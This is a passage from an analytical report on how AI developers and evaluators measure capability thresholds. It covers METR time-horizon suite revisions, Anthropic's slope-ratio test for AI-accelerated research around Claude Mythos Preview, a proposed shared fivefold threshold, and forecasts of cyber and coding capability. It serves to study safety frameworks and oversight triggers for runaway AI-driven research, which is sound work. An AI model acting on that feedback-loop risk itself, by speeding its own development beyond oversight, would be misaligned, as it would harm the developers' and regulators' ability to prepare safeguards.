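Seven models don't determine the line precisely. Interpolating between the two nearest models gives almost the same equivalent as the line for three hours (4 h 7 min), but a different one for two hours (2 h 54 min). The table of common models also has no entries between 8.5 and 56 minutes. Beyond the strongest common model, the line is guesswork. It converts 167 hours on the old suite into about 675 hours on the new one, or four working months, although neither suite has tasks anywhere near that long.

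### Common tasks

The 102 tasks that are unchanged between the two suites provide a separate check. METR has published the results of individual runs on both suites, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 41,629 runs in the older release and 24,008 in the newer one. An outsider could use these runs to recalculate each model's horizon on the shared tasks alone. If the old and new runs gave similar horizons, the remaining difference between the suites would come from the tasks METR added, removed or changed.

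The 13 tasks that kept their definition but got a new human time can also be used to link success rates between the two versions of the suite, because a model's success rate on them should be the same before and after the revision. They can't be used to link horizons directly, because each task now counts as longer or shorter work.

The tasks shared by an old and a new suite have to cover the whole range of difficulty, and METR's suites share few at the upper end. The old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so at least 17 of the 31 in the new suite have no counterpart of that length in the old one. The link between the two suites is therefore weakest in the range where developers would set the next thresholds.

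The shared tasks must also stay equally difficult. If some of them leak into the training data of newer models, those models will do better on them without being more capable in general. The higher scores would then be counted as a gain in ability when the results are linked, and the estimated crossing date would be too early. Exam boards have the same problem when students pass on questions that are later reused.

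### Models that can no longer be run

Evaluators can measure a model on both the old and new tasks only while they can still run it. OpenAI and other companies withdraw old models, and METR cites this as one reason its new results cover only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. It ran one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, but it had to use the old software. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required substantial changes to the tools that let models act on a computer.

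METR also skipped models that were far from the frontier at release. This saves work and usually does little harm, but leaving out a model that was briefly in the lead can change a crossing date. On the old suite, xAI's Grok 4, released on July 9, 2025, scored 109 minutes, more than o3. METR's January table has no new score for it. If the new tasks had lengthened its horizon by 29%, as they did for o3, it would have reached about 140 minutes, and the crossing date for a 130-minute cut-off would be July 9 instead of August 7.

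If a model has been withdrawn, its saved results can partly substitute for running it again. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model uses the results of many systems to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Results from AI models that attempted both old and new tasks could put all the tasks on one scale, and an old model could then be placed on that scale using only its saved results on old tasks. The method would still need some models to have attempted both sets of tasks, and it would be uncertain for old models whose results come mostly from tasks METR has since removed or changed.

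Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are easier to keep available for later testing. METR has already measured several, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, and could run them on future suites as long as its software still supports them. Their main drawback is that they may be too weak to help link very long tasks.

### Drift over repeated revisions

After several revisions, the first and latest suites may have few tasks or models in common. The evaluator can then compare them only by linking the first suite to the second, the second to the third, and so on, and each link adds some error.

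Suppose each link typically adds a 10% error to the horizon length, which equals 18 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. After four links, the typical error is 36 days if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and about 72 days if they all go in the same direction. Errors in the same direction are plausible for AI evaluations, because most revisions have the same cause (the suite has too few tasks that are hard for the strongest models), and evaluators may make similar choices each time.

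Errors in slope compound. If METR made a second revision that stretched the scale by another factor of 1.27, and nobody corrected for either revision, a doubling time of 165 days would become 102 days without any change in the models.

Economists call a related problem chain drift. Statistical offices update the basket of goods in a price index because shops stop selling old products, and they calculate the index by multiplying together the changes from one period to the next. Suppose a basket contains two goods, and the price of one doubles and then returns to its original level while the other stays constant. An index that averages the price ratios rises by 50% and then falls by 25%, so it ends 12.5% above its starting point even though both prices are back where they began. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids the error in this example.

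The same choice affects METR's scores. The simple average of the seven percentage changes in METR's table is a rise of about 4%, while averaging the logarithms gives a fall of about 4%. An evaluator who used the first figure to link the suites would adjust the cut-off in the wrong direction, and could repeat the mistake at every revision. Comparing the first suite directly with the latest one, using whatever tasks and models are still available, would show whether errors had accumulated over the revisions.

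Changes in the kind of task are harder to correct for. METR scores its tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals or missing information. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an average of 3.2 features per task, with no task having more than 8. METR's January additions came from the same collection as much of the old suite, so a single line could link the two reasonably well. Its November 2026 update included more open-ended work. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. But as Newsroom America reported, it is harder to apply when success is difficult to define or slow to confirm.

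Models trained heavily in this way may therefore gain much more on the old tasks than on the new ones, while other models show a smaller gap. The conversion between suites would then depend on which models the evaluator used to calculate it. No single cut-off on a suite of open-ended tasks would match three hours on the original suite, so the developer would have to set a new threshold instead of converting the old one.

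## Thresholds set on the rate of progress

A threshold on the rate of progress compares the recent measured rate with an earlier one, and a change of benchmarks can alter either. A developer that changes its benchmark suite can usually convert an old cut-off score into a new one, at least roughly, but this kind of threshold has no cut-off score to convert.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use thresholds of this kind for automated AI research. The danger is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company wants its threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

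### What the three developers require

Anterola and colleagues reproduce the wording of all three thresholds, which the table condenses.

| Developer | Required pace | Compared with | Duration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Double | The pace expected without significant AI contributions | Two years' progress in one year | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
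| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the faster pace |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated | The developer has used the model to accelerate AI development |

Anthropic counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one. Its policy gives the example of a normal year in which training runs grow threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain would be roughly 81-fold in one year. Anthropic expects diminishing returns to research effort, so doubling the pace would take far more than doubling the number of researchers or the amount of code each one writes.

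OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would have to take four weeks. But OpenAI doesn't say how large an improvement must be to count as a generation, and Google DeepMind doesn't say how much acceleration counts as substantial.

Anthropic's policy has a second test for the same threshold, based on its models' level of ability rather than the pace of progress. The threshold counts as crossed if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

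### Why a pace is harder to measure than a level

Errors in scores distort an estimate of pace most when the models are close together in time. On Anthropic's index, the AECI, the 95% intervals for two models from the summer of 2026 extend roughly 4 to 5 points on either side of the score, which corresponds to a typical error of a little over 2 points. The table shows how an error of 2 points changes an estimated slope.

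| Models used to estimate the slope | Typical error in the slope | Share of a 15.7-point yearly pace |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models spread evenly over two years | 1.1 points a year | 7% |
| Two models 134 days apart | 7.7 points a year | 49% |
| Two models 61 days apart | 16.9 points a year | 108% |

Claude Mythos Preview came 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 and 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6. The calculation treats the errors as independent, but models that share benchmarks probably share some of their errors, so the true figures may be lower. Even if halved, the error for two models 61 days apart would be more than half of the normal pace.

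Anthropic compares the measured pace of progress with a baseline that nobody can observe, the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. It can estimate this baseline from older models, but its staff, tools and computing power have changed since those models were built. A company could double its pace by buying more computers, without automating any research.

Anthropic checks for general acceleration in progress to rule out acceleration caused by AI. If it finds none, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't causing any, and if it finds some, it has to investigate the cause. This seems a sensible shortcut, but it could fail if automation were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress without AI had fallen to half its old pace, a steady overall pace would mean that progress was already twice as fast as it would be without AI.

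### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced its pace measurement with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It started from Epoch AI's method and placed about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks were internal to Anthropic. Anthropic treated different configurations of a model, such as with and without written-out reasoning, as separate models. Only a few benchmarks and models connect the internal scores to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing its index with Epoch AI's.

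Anthropic then took the best configuration of each Claude model and dropped every model that did not beat all earlier ones. This leaves very few data points. A trend Anthropic later fitted to the frontier up to Opus 4.6 used only eight.

Anthropic drew a line in two straight pieces through these points, with one slope before a chosen date (the breakpoint) and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic repeated the calculation with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes that produced the lowest and highest ratios.

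| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

One ratio is just under 2 and the other is far above it. The earlier slope is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later slope, which depends on one or two models. Raising Mythos Preview's score by about one point would probably have brought the lower ratio up to 2.

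The essay calculates how quickly METR's time horizons would double if their growth sped up in proportion to each ratio. A doubling time of three months would fall to 1.6 months at the lower ratio and 0.7 months at the higher one. Five more doublings would then take eight months or three and a half months, respectively.

The higher ratio is probably too high. A slope of 67.4 points a year implies a rise of 11 points in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the essay estimates a rise of only about 8 points from Anthropic's graph. Only Mythos Preview comes after this breakpoint, so if the earlier line passes below Opus 4.6's score, the later line has to start lower and climb more steeply to reach Mythos Preview. The essay's title comes from the higher ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the earlier rate equals 8.6 months of earlier progress. Based on the scores themselves, the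 gain was worth about six months.

Anthropic checked the result in several ways. It refitted the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to get error bars for the scores. It removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the scale for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This last check is well chosen because the newest score is usually the least certain, but Anthropic doesn't report numerical results for it.

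Anthropic says that removing benchmarks and models confirmed the "relative stability" of the slope ratio. Yet it concludes that the size of the bend varies significantly with changes to the data and method. Both can be true if the trend bends upwards in every version, but by very different amounts.

The error bars are probably too narrow to show how much the result would change with another choice of benchmarks, because two random selections of 80% share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average of independent results, scores from such selections spread half as widely as scores from entirely new sets of benchmarks.

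Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is also a selection. Most of them are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depends on the few that remain. The essay adds that Anthropic may optimize its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. This would change the slope of the trend only if Anthropic did it more for Mythos Preview than for earlier models.

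### A common threshold of five times the trend

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold that all three developers could share. A model would cross it by causing AI progress to run at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They measure the pace as

$$r_{n,k} = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}$$

$C_n$ is the index score of a company's $n$th frontier model, and $t_n$ is its release date. That model is compared with the one $k$ places earlier in the sequence, which must be at least three months older. The threshold is crossed when the recent pace, $r_{n,k}$, is at least five times the baseline pace, $r_0$. The baseline has to cover a fixed period. Otherwise, a gradual acceleration would raise it along with the recent pace, and the ratio might never reach five.

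With the three-month period, Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both put a company 12 months ahead of the old trend. A year at double the pace gains 12 months, and so do three months at five times the pace, which gains four extra months every month. This assumes that the pace in 2024, OpenAI's baseline, was the same as the average for 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic formerly used.

The thresholds still don't trigger in the same cases. A company that sustained four times the old pace for a year would end up three years ahead of the trend without crossing the fivefold threshold. Anterola and colleagues intend that threshold as a minimum that companies can make stricter.

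The test of Mythos Preview used Anthropic's scores, read from the graph in the system card. The baseline was the gain from Claude 3 Opus, at 122, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 138, which came out 357 days later. That is 16.36 points a year. Opus 4.6 was too recent to be the comparison model under the three-month rule, so the test used Opus 4.5, at 145. From there to Mythos Preview, at 161, the pace was 43.58 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline. Comparing with Opus 4.6, at 152, would give 3.29 times the baseline.

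The same scores show how much the result depends on the comparison model. The table adds a comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet that spans a little over a year.

| Comparison model | Gap | Ratio for Mythos Preview | Score needed for a ratio of 2 | Score needed for a ratio of 5 | Effect of one extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 days | 3.29 | 157.5 | 165.7 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 days | 2.66 | 157 | 175 | 0.17 |
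| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 407 days | 1.26 | 174.5 | 229 | 0.05 |

Compared with Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview was clearly below the fivefold threshold and would have needed 14 more points to reach it. Without the three-month rule, it would have needed fewer than five more points, which is not far outside the likely error. The rule therefore helps prevent false alarms when a company releases two models in quick succession.

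A threshold set at double the pace of progress is much more sensitive to the period over which progress is measured. Leaving aside the cause of the acceleration, progress measured over two or four months crosses the threshold on April 7, 2026, while progress measured over 13 months does not cross it. The 13-month comparison is closest to Anthropic's definition of two years' progress in one. But Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects, so it could declare a crossing before a full year had passed.

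Whether the measured pace doubled also depends on a choice between two reasonable ways of drawing a line. Anthropic fits a two-piece line with a breakpoint at Opus 4.5 and gets a ratio of 1.86. Anterola and colleagues draw a line directly between two models and get 2.66 for the same period. Their baselines are close, at 15.5 and 16.36 points a year. Most of the difference arises because Anthropic's fit uses all the frontier models, so its later line need not start at Opus 4.5's own score.

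Release dates add further uncertainty, because a company can use a model internally for weeks before announcing it. An early version of Mythos Preview entered internal use on February 24, 42 days before the announcement. Using that date for Mythos Preview but keeping the release date for Opus 4.5 raises the ratio from 2.66 to 3.9. If Opus 4.5 also spent 42 days in internal use before its release, using the internal dates for both models leaves the ratio at 2.66.

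### Stable trends and unstable recent slopes

Anterola and colleagues defend their use of the index by citing Ho and colleagues, who found that the slopes stayed stable when they left out randomly selected benchmarks. Anthropic, which uses nearly the same method, says its results are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, but that claim is about a different part of the calculation.

Ho and colleagues measured a trend over several years and many models, so a benchmark that overstates one model's ability moves the trend line little. A 20% error in the baseline, roughly the edge of their 95% range, would put the ratio for Mythos Preview between 2.2 and 3.3. This would not change whether the model crosses a threshold set at either double or five times the baseline pace.

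The recent slope is not robust in this way because it rests on two or three models, so a benchmark that overstates the newest model's ability raises the slope directly. The robustness that Ho and colleagues found therefore supports the baseline in the fivefold proposal but provides little evidence about the recent pace, which determines whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Whether automation caused the bend

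Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The main factor was its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, based on staff experience, that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic also gave four reasons for thinking that the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI.

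The most direct reason is that people made the advances. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved, who confirmed that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. If this is right, it settles what caused the bend. Outsiders can check this reason least, because Anthropic keeps the details of the research secret. Anthropic says it gave external reviewers more detail and refers readers to a section on external testing, but that section describes how well the model did on research tasks and contains no reviewer's opinion on who made the advances.

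Anthropic also points out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. This is correct, and Anterola and colleagues make the same point about their own formula. Neither the observed bend nor a modest slope could therefore show whether Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. If the model doubled the pace of research from February 2026, the effect would show only in its successors' scores.

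Third, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic argues that this less than doubles the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace this way would require making staff roughly forty times as productive.

The essay on the Mythos Preview jump compares this with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. To see how far apart the two positions are, suppose that a productivity uplift of $u$ multiplies the pace of progress by $u^{\alpha}$.

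| Estimate | Implied $\alpha$ | Pace at a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3 times | 40-fold |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.75 times | 5.6-fold |

By Greenblatt's estimate, a fairly small further improvement in the models would cross the threshold. The survey is too crude to distinguish a fourfold uplift from a 5.6-fold one. It was an informal Slack poll with 130 voluntary responses. Staff chose from fixed options, and the question included an example of a 1.25-fold uplift, which may have influenced their answers. The question covered core team projects, which may leave out work such as planning and coordination. Anthropic doesn't expect quick reactions to such a question to give reliable figures.

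Anthropic's last reason is that when it investigated early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions proved smaller than reported. In some cases of apparent discovery, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concedes that it mostly checked positive claims. It would therefore have missed contributions that nobody reported.

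Anthropic describes these four reasons as independent, but they relate to different questions. The interviews concern the cause of the bend, while the survey and the follow-up of early claims concern the help Mythos Preview now gives. The public evidence that AI did not cause the bend therefore comes almost entirely from the interviews.

The jump has other plausible explanations that don't involve automation. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the next model's system card, attributes it to Mythos Preview's larger size. Greenblatt speculates that Anthropic used about $10^{27}$ computing operations to train Mythos Preview. According to the essay on the jump, this is roughly what the long-term trend in training compute predicts, though it could still be a large increase for Anthropic.

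Anterola and colleagues doubt that the cause of faster progress should matter so much. Their threshold refers to a model "causing" faster progress, but their formula measures only the pace. They argue that faster progress makes other dangers worse whatever its source, because defences have less time to adapt. Anthropic objects that a threshold based only on overall pace would also be crossed when a company hired more people or bought more computers. Both points seem right. Outsiders can verify a pace threshold more easily, but Anthropic's version is closer to the feedback loop the company worries about. Anterola and colleagues suggest partial checks on the cause, such as whether scores on AI research benchmarks are also rising unusually fast and whether spending on computing power has departed from its trend.

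### The models after Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the trend through earlier models, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't speeding up research, because it had little time to contribute.

In the card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the slope of the frontier up to Opus 4.6 at 13.6 points a year, compared with 15.7 in the Mythos Preview analysis. The difference could come from new data or from fitting one line instead of two segments. If the later slope stayed at 28.8, a baseline of 13.6 would raise Anthropic's lowest ratio of later to earlier slope from 1.86 to 2.12, so all of its breakpoints would show at least a doubling.

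The benchmarks behind the scores also kept changing.

| System card | AECI scores | Benchmarks used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview about 161 (read from the graph) | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview 158.3, Opus 4.8 155.5, Opus 4.7 154.1 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5 162.1, Mythos 5 161.3 | 40 for Opus 5, 67 for Mythos 5 |

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8, it used fewer than half as many benchmarks as before. Mythos Preview's score fell by about 2.7 points, equivalent to two months of progress at the earlier pace, although the model was the same. Its lead over Opus 4.7 hardly changed, falling from about 4.5 points to 4.2. The smaller set therefore seems to have lowered recent models' scores by similar amounts, which matters for a fixed score threshold but not for a comparison between these two models. Calculating the effect on the slope ratio would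 require new scores for Opus 4.5 and older models.

Anthropic did not recalculate the ratio for Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8 because neither scored higher than Mythos Preview, and it applied its earlier verdict to both. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 set a new high, so Anthropic assessed the threshold again. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that capability was improving at a roughly constant rate and was not accelerating further.

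This pattern is what one would expect from a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. A jump of $J$ points raises the ratio measured from a model just before it to

$$\text{ratio} = 1 + \frac{J}{r_0\,T}$$

where $T$ is the time since that model, in years. With Anthropic's later figures, a jump of 5.8 points and a baseline of 13.6 points a year, the ratio stays above 2 for 156 days and then falls below it. A lasting acceleration would keep the ratio high. The difference only becomes visible after several months.

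Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored nominally higher than Mythos 5. But their 95% intervals overlapped (158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5), so Anthropic considered the two indistinguishable. It left Opus 5 out of the frontier and did not update the slope ratio. The method in the Mythos Preview card keeps any model that advances the frontier, and Opus 5 did so by its point estimate. Including it would have lowered the recent slope, so leaving it out did not make Anthropic's progress look slower.

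The ratios below come from applying Anterola and colleagues' rule to these models, with Opus 5 counted as a frontier model. They are rough because the scores come from different editions of the AECI.

| Model | Latest comparison model at least three months older | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.5 | 16 points in 134 days | 2.66 |
| Mythos 5 | Opus 4.6 | 9.3 points in 124 days | 1.67 |
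| Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | 1.1 points in 108 days | 0.23 |

The last ratio would be 0.78 if it used the score of 158.3 that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview on the smaller set of benchmarks. Neither figure is precise enough to show that progress slowed. Anthropic reruns the whole fit whenever it adds models, and it describes the resulting changes in past scores as well within the error bars. But a change within those error bars can more than triple a ratio measured over three or four months.

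Opus 5 was the first model in Anthropic's Opus class to score above the old trend. This weakens the idea that Mythos Preview's jump came only from its size, unless Anthropic has since found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model. Anthropic calls the evidence inconclusive and does not regard Opus 5 as a sign of a further change in slope.

Anthropic again decided that a model had not crossed the threshold, first with Mythos 5 and then with Opus 5. In both cases it relied partly on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. For Opus 5, it reported that these measures showed a meaningful acceleration, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement, but not a sustained doubling caused by AI. They also showed no sudden change when staff began using the model.

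Anthropic publishes little of this evidence, for competitive reasons, but has shown some to outsiders. When METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company supplied unpublished results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

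## Forecasting a crossing from evaluation trends

Safeguards can take months to build, so developers and regulators also want to know when a future model will cross a threshold. To estimate that date, a forecaster has to extrapolate a score and decide what score counts as crossing the threshold. The evaluation suite affects both steps because it determines how fast the score has been rising and what a given score means.

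METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, illustrates the second step. One of its cyber thresholds is crossed when a model could carry out damaging attacks on its own, at a cost comparable to or below that of human experts. To make this measurable, METR equates it with a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A forecaster can then extrapolate the trend in time horizons to estimate when it will reach eight hours. If eight hours is the wrong equivalent, the date will be wrong even if the horizon grows exactly as predicted.

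### The European requirement

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* have to make such forecasts. The chapter is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must divide major risks into measurable tiers defined by what models can do. For each risk, a company estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached.

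The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The company also promises to use its best efforts to gather relevant information by monitoring models after release. But the code doesn't require a particular benchmark suite or forecasting method, so two companies with equally capable models could give dates months apart because they use different tests.

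The code lets companies draw on joint forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a Commission taskforce of signatories considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. If the companies define their tiers with different tests, an average of their dates would be hard to interpret, because each date would refer to a different event.

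### Three ways to extrapolate

The simplest method fits an S-shaped curve to the record scores on one benchmark:

$$y = \sigma(at + b)$$

Here $y$ is the score, $t$ is the release date and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from METR's model. The curve reaches a cut-off $y^*$ on the date

$$t^* = \frac{1}{a}\left(\ln\frac{y^*}{1-y^*} - b\right)$$

This method needs only one benchmark, but a new benchmark may have just a handful of record scores to fit.

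Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, also test a method that goes through a measure of general ability, $z$. They extrapolate ability in a straight line and then convert it into a benchmark score:

$$z = ct + d \qquad\qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

The second equation follows the "observational scaling laws" that Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024. They found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores, so one measure of ability could plausibly predict scores on many benchmarks.

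Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y = \sigma(ect + ed + f)$, which has the same form as the direct method's equation. But this method lets the forecaster use more data. Every frontier model with an ability score helps estimate the pace $c$, even if nobody has run it on the benchmark, and weaker models help estimate $e$ and $f$.

Pimpale and colleagues compare two measures of ability. The first, PC-1, is the main factor in a table of benchmark scores, so it depends on which benchmarks are in the table and stops rising once models saturate all of them. The second is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. Elo ratings don't saturate, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

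Forecasters who use time horizons count the doublings left before the horizon reaches the cut-off. Because the horizon has no fixed maximum, they can extend the trend to tasks of any length, but nobody can check it beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

### Testing the methods on past models

In a backtest, forecasters fit a method to older results and check how well it predicts newer ones. Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

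| What the forecaster predicts first | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark score itself | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

When forecasts started from release dates, using a measure of ability as an intermediate step cut the error by a quarter to a third. These results are encouraging but limited, because few of the 38 models were at the frontier and some of the test periods lasted only two months. They provide little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, which a developer would need to prepare safeguards.

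### How forecasts from 2025 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings to forecast AI agents' scores on three benchmarks, because nearly all frontier models have a rating. SWE-bench Verified tests software work, Cybench tests hacking and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts' performance.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort put into improving a model's performance through better scaffolds, tools and prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

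| Cut-off | Elicitation | Forecast date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | High | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | Low | January 2028 | |
| 90% on Cybench | High | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| 90% on Cybench | Low | June 2027 | |
| 1 on RE-Bench | Low | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The choice of scaffold moves the SWE-bench date by 22 months but the Cybench date by only six, probably because developers had put less work into scaffolds for Cybench. A company that forecasts with a basic scaffold but later tests with its best one should therefore expect its system to cross the threshold earlier than predicted.

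The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87% for January 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025. If that was still the best score in January, the forecast was about six points too high, or roughly three months too early at the rate of progress it implied. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because most of their data predated models that could reason at length.

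One possible reason is that the forecast assumes models can eventually score 100% on SWE-bench Verified, but faulty tests can make some problems impossible to pass. If models could solve at most 95% of the problems, the same curve would predict about 83% for January 2026, and the 90% crossing would come four to five months later.

Forecasts of time horizons underestimated how fast they would grow. On METR's original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. If horizons had doubled every 207 days from there, the rate Kwa and colleagues had found, they would have reached 289 minutes at the end of June 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same suite 217 days earlier. With their 143-day doubling time for 2024 models, the forecast would have been only 65 days late. Since both scores come from the original suite, later changes to the tasks can't explain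 either error.

### The UK's cyber forecasts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has quickly had to revise its estimate of AI progress in hacking. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

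An eightfold increase in task length takes three doublings, or 24 months at the November pace and 14 months at the February pace. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability, so a model with eight times that horizon could complete tasks of a little over two hours at the same reliability.

To check the February estimate, AISI left out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, three doublings would take 12 to 15 months. That range is narrow, but AISI's best estimate three months earlier would have put the date almost ten months later. The check measures how much the fit depends on each existing model, but not how much the next few models will change the trend. AISI doesn't say how much of the change between the two estimates came from new models and how much from other changes in the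 analysis.

Only six tasks in the suite take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. In the May results, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six. On these tasks it would seem to meet the eight-hour cyber threshold in METR's template, but the tasks are too short to measure how much further the model's ability extends.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, because without a limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six long tasks every time under the limit, and solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. In AISI's larger simulated attacks, recent models gained more than older ones from extra tokens. If the same is true of the shorter tasks, the limit makes progress look slower than it is.

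AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The agreement between two separately built suites is good evidence that horizons were doubling every four or five months. It is weaker evidence about when AI will cross a threshold, because AISI and METR measured many of the same models and both test skills close to software engineering. AISI cautions that its results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

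These revisions are fast compared with the European code, which requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model. In that time, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at AISI's November pace and 5.9-fold at its February pace.

### Why one forecast moved by a year and a half

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will become an "Automated Coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

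METR's new suite was part of the reason, but the forecasters also added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to their data and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The AI Futures Project doesn't say how much each change contributed, but a simple extrapolation gives some idea of their relative size. The figures below start from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and assume a constant doubling time and 2,000 working hours in a year.

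| Doubling time | Required horizon | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 68 months |
| 4.5 months | 3 years | 55 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 49 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 43 months |

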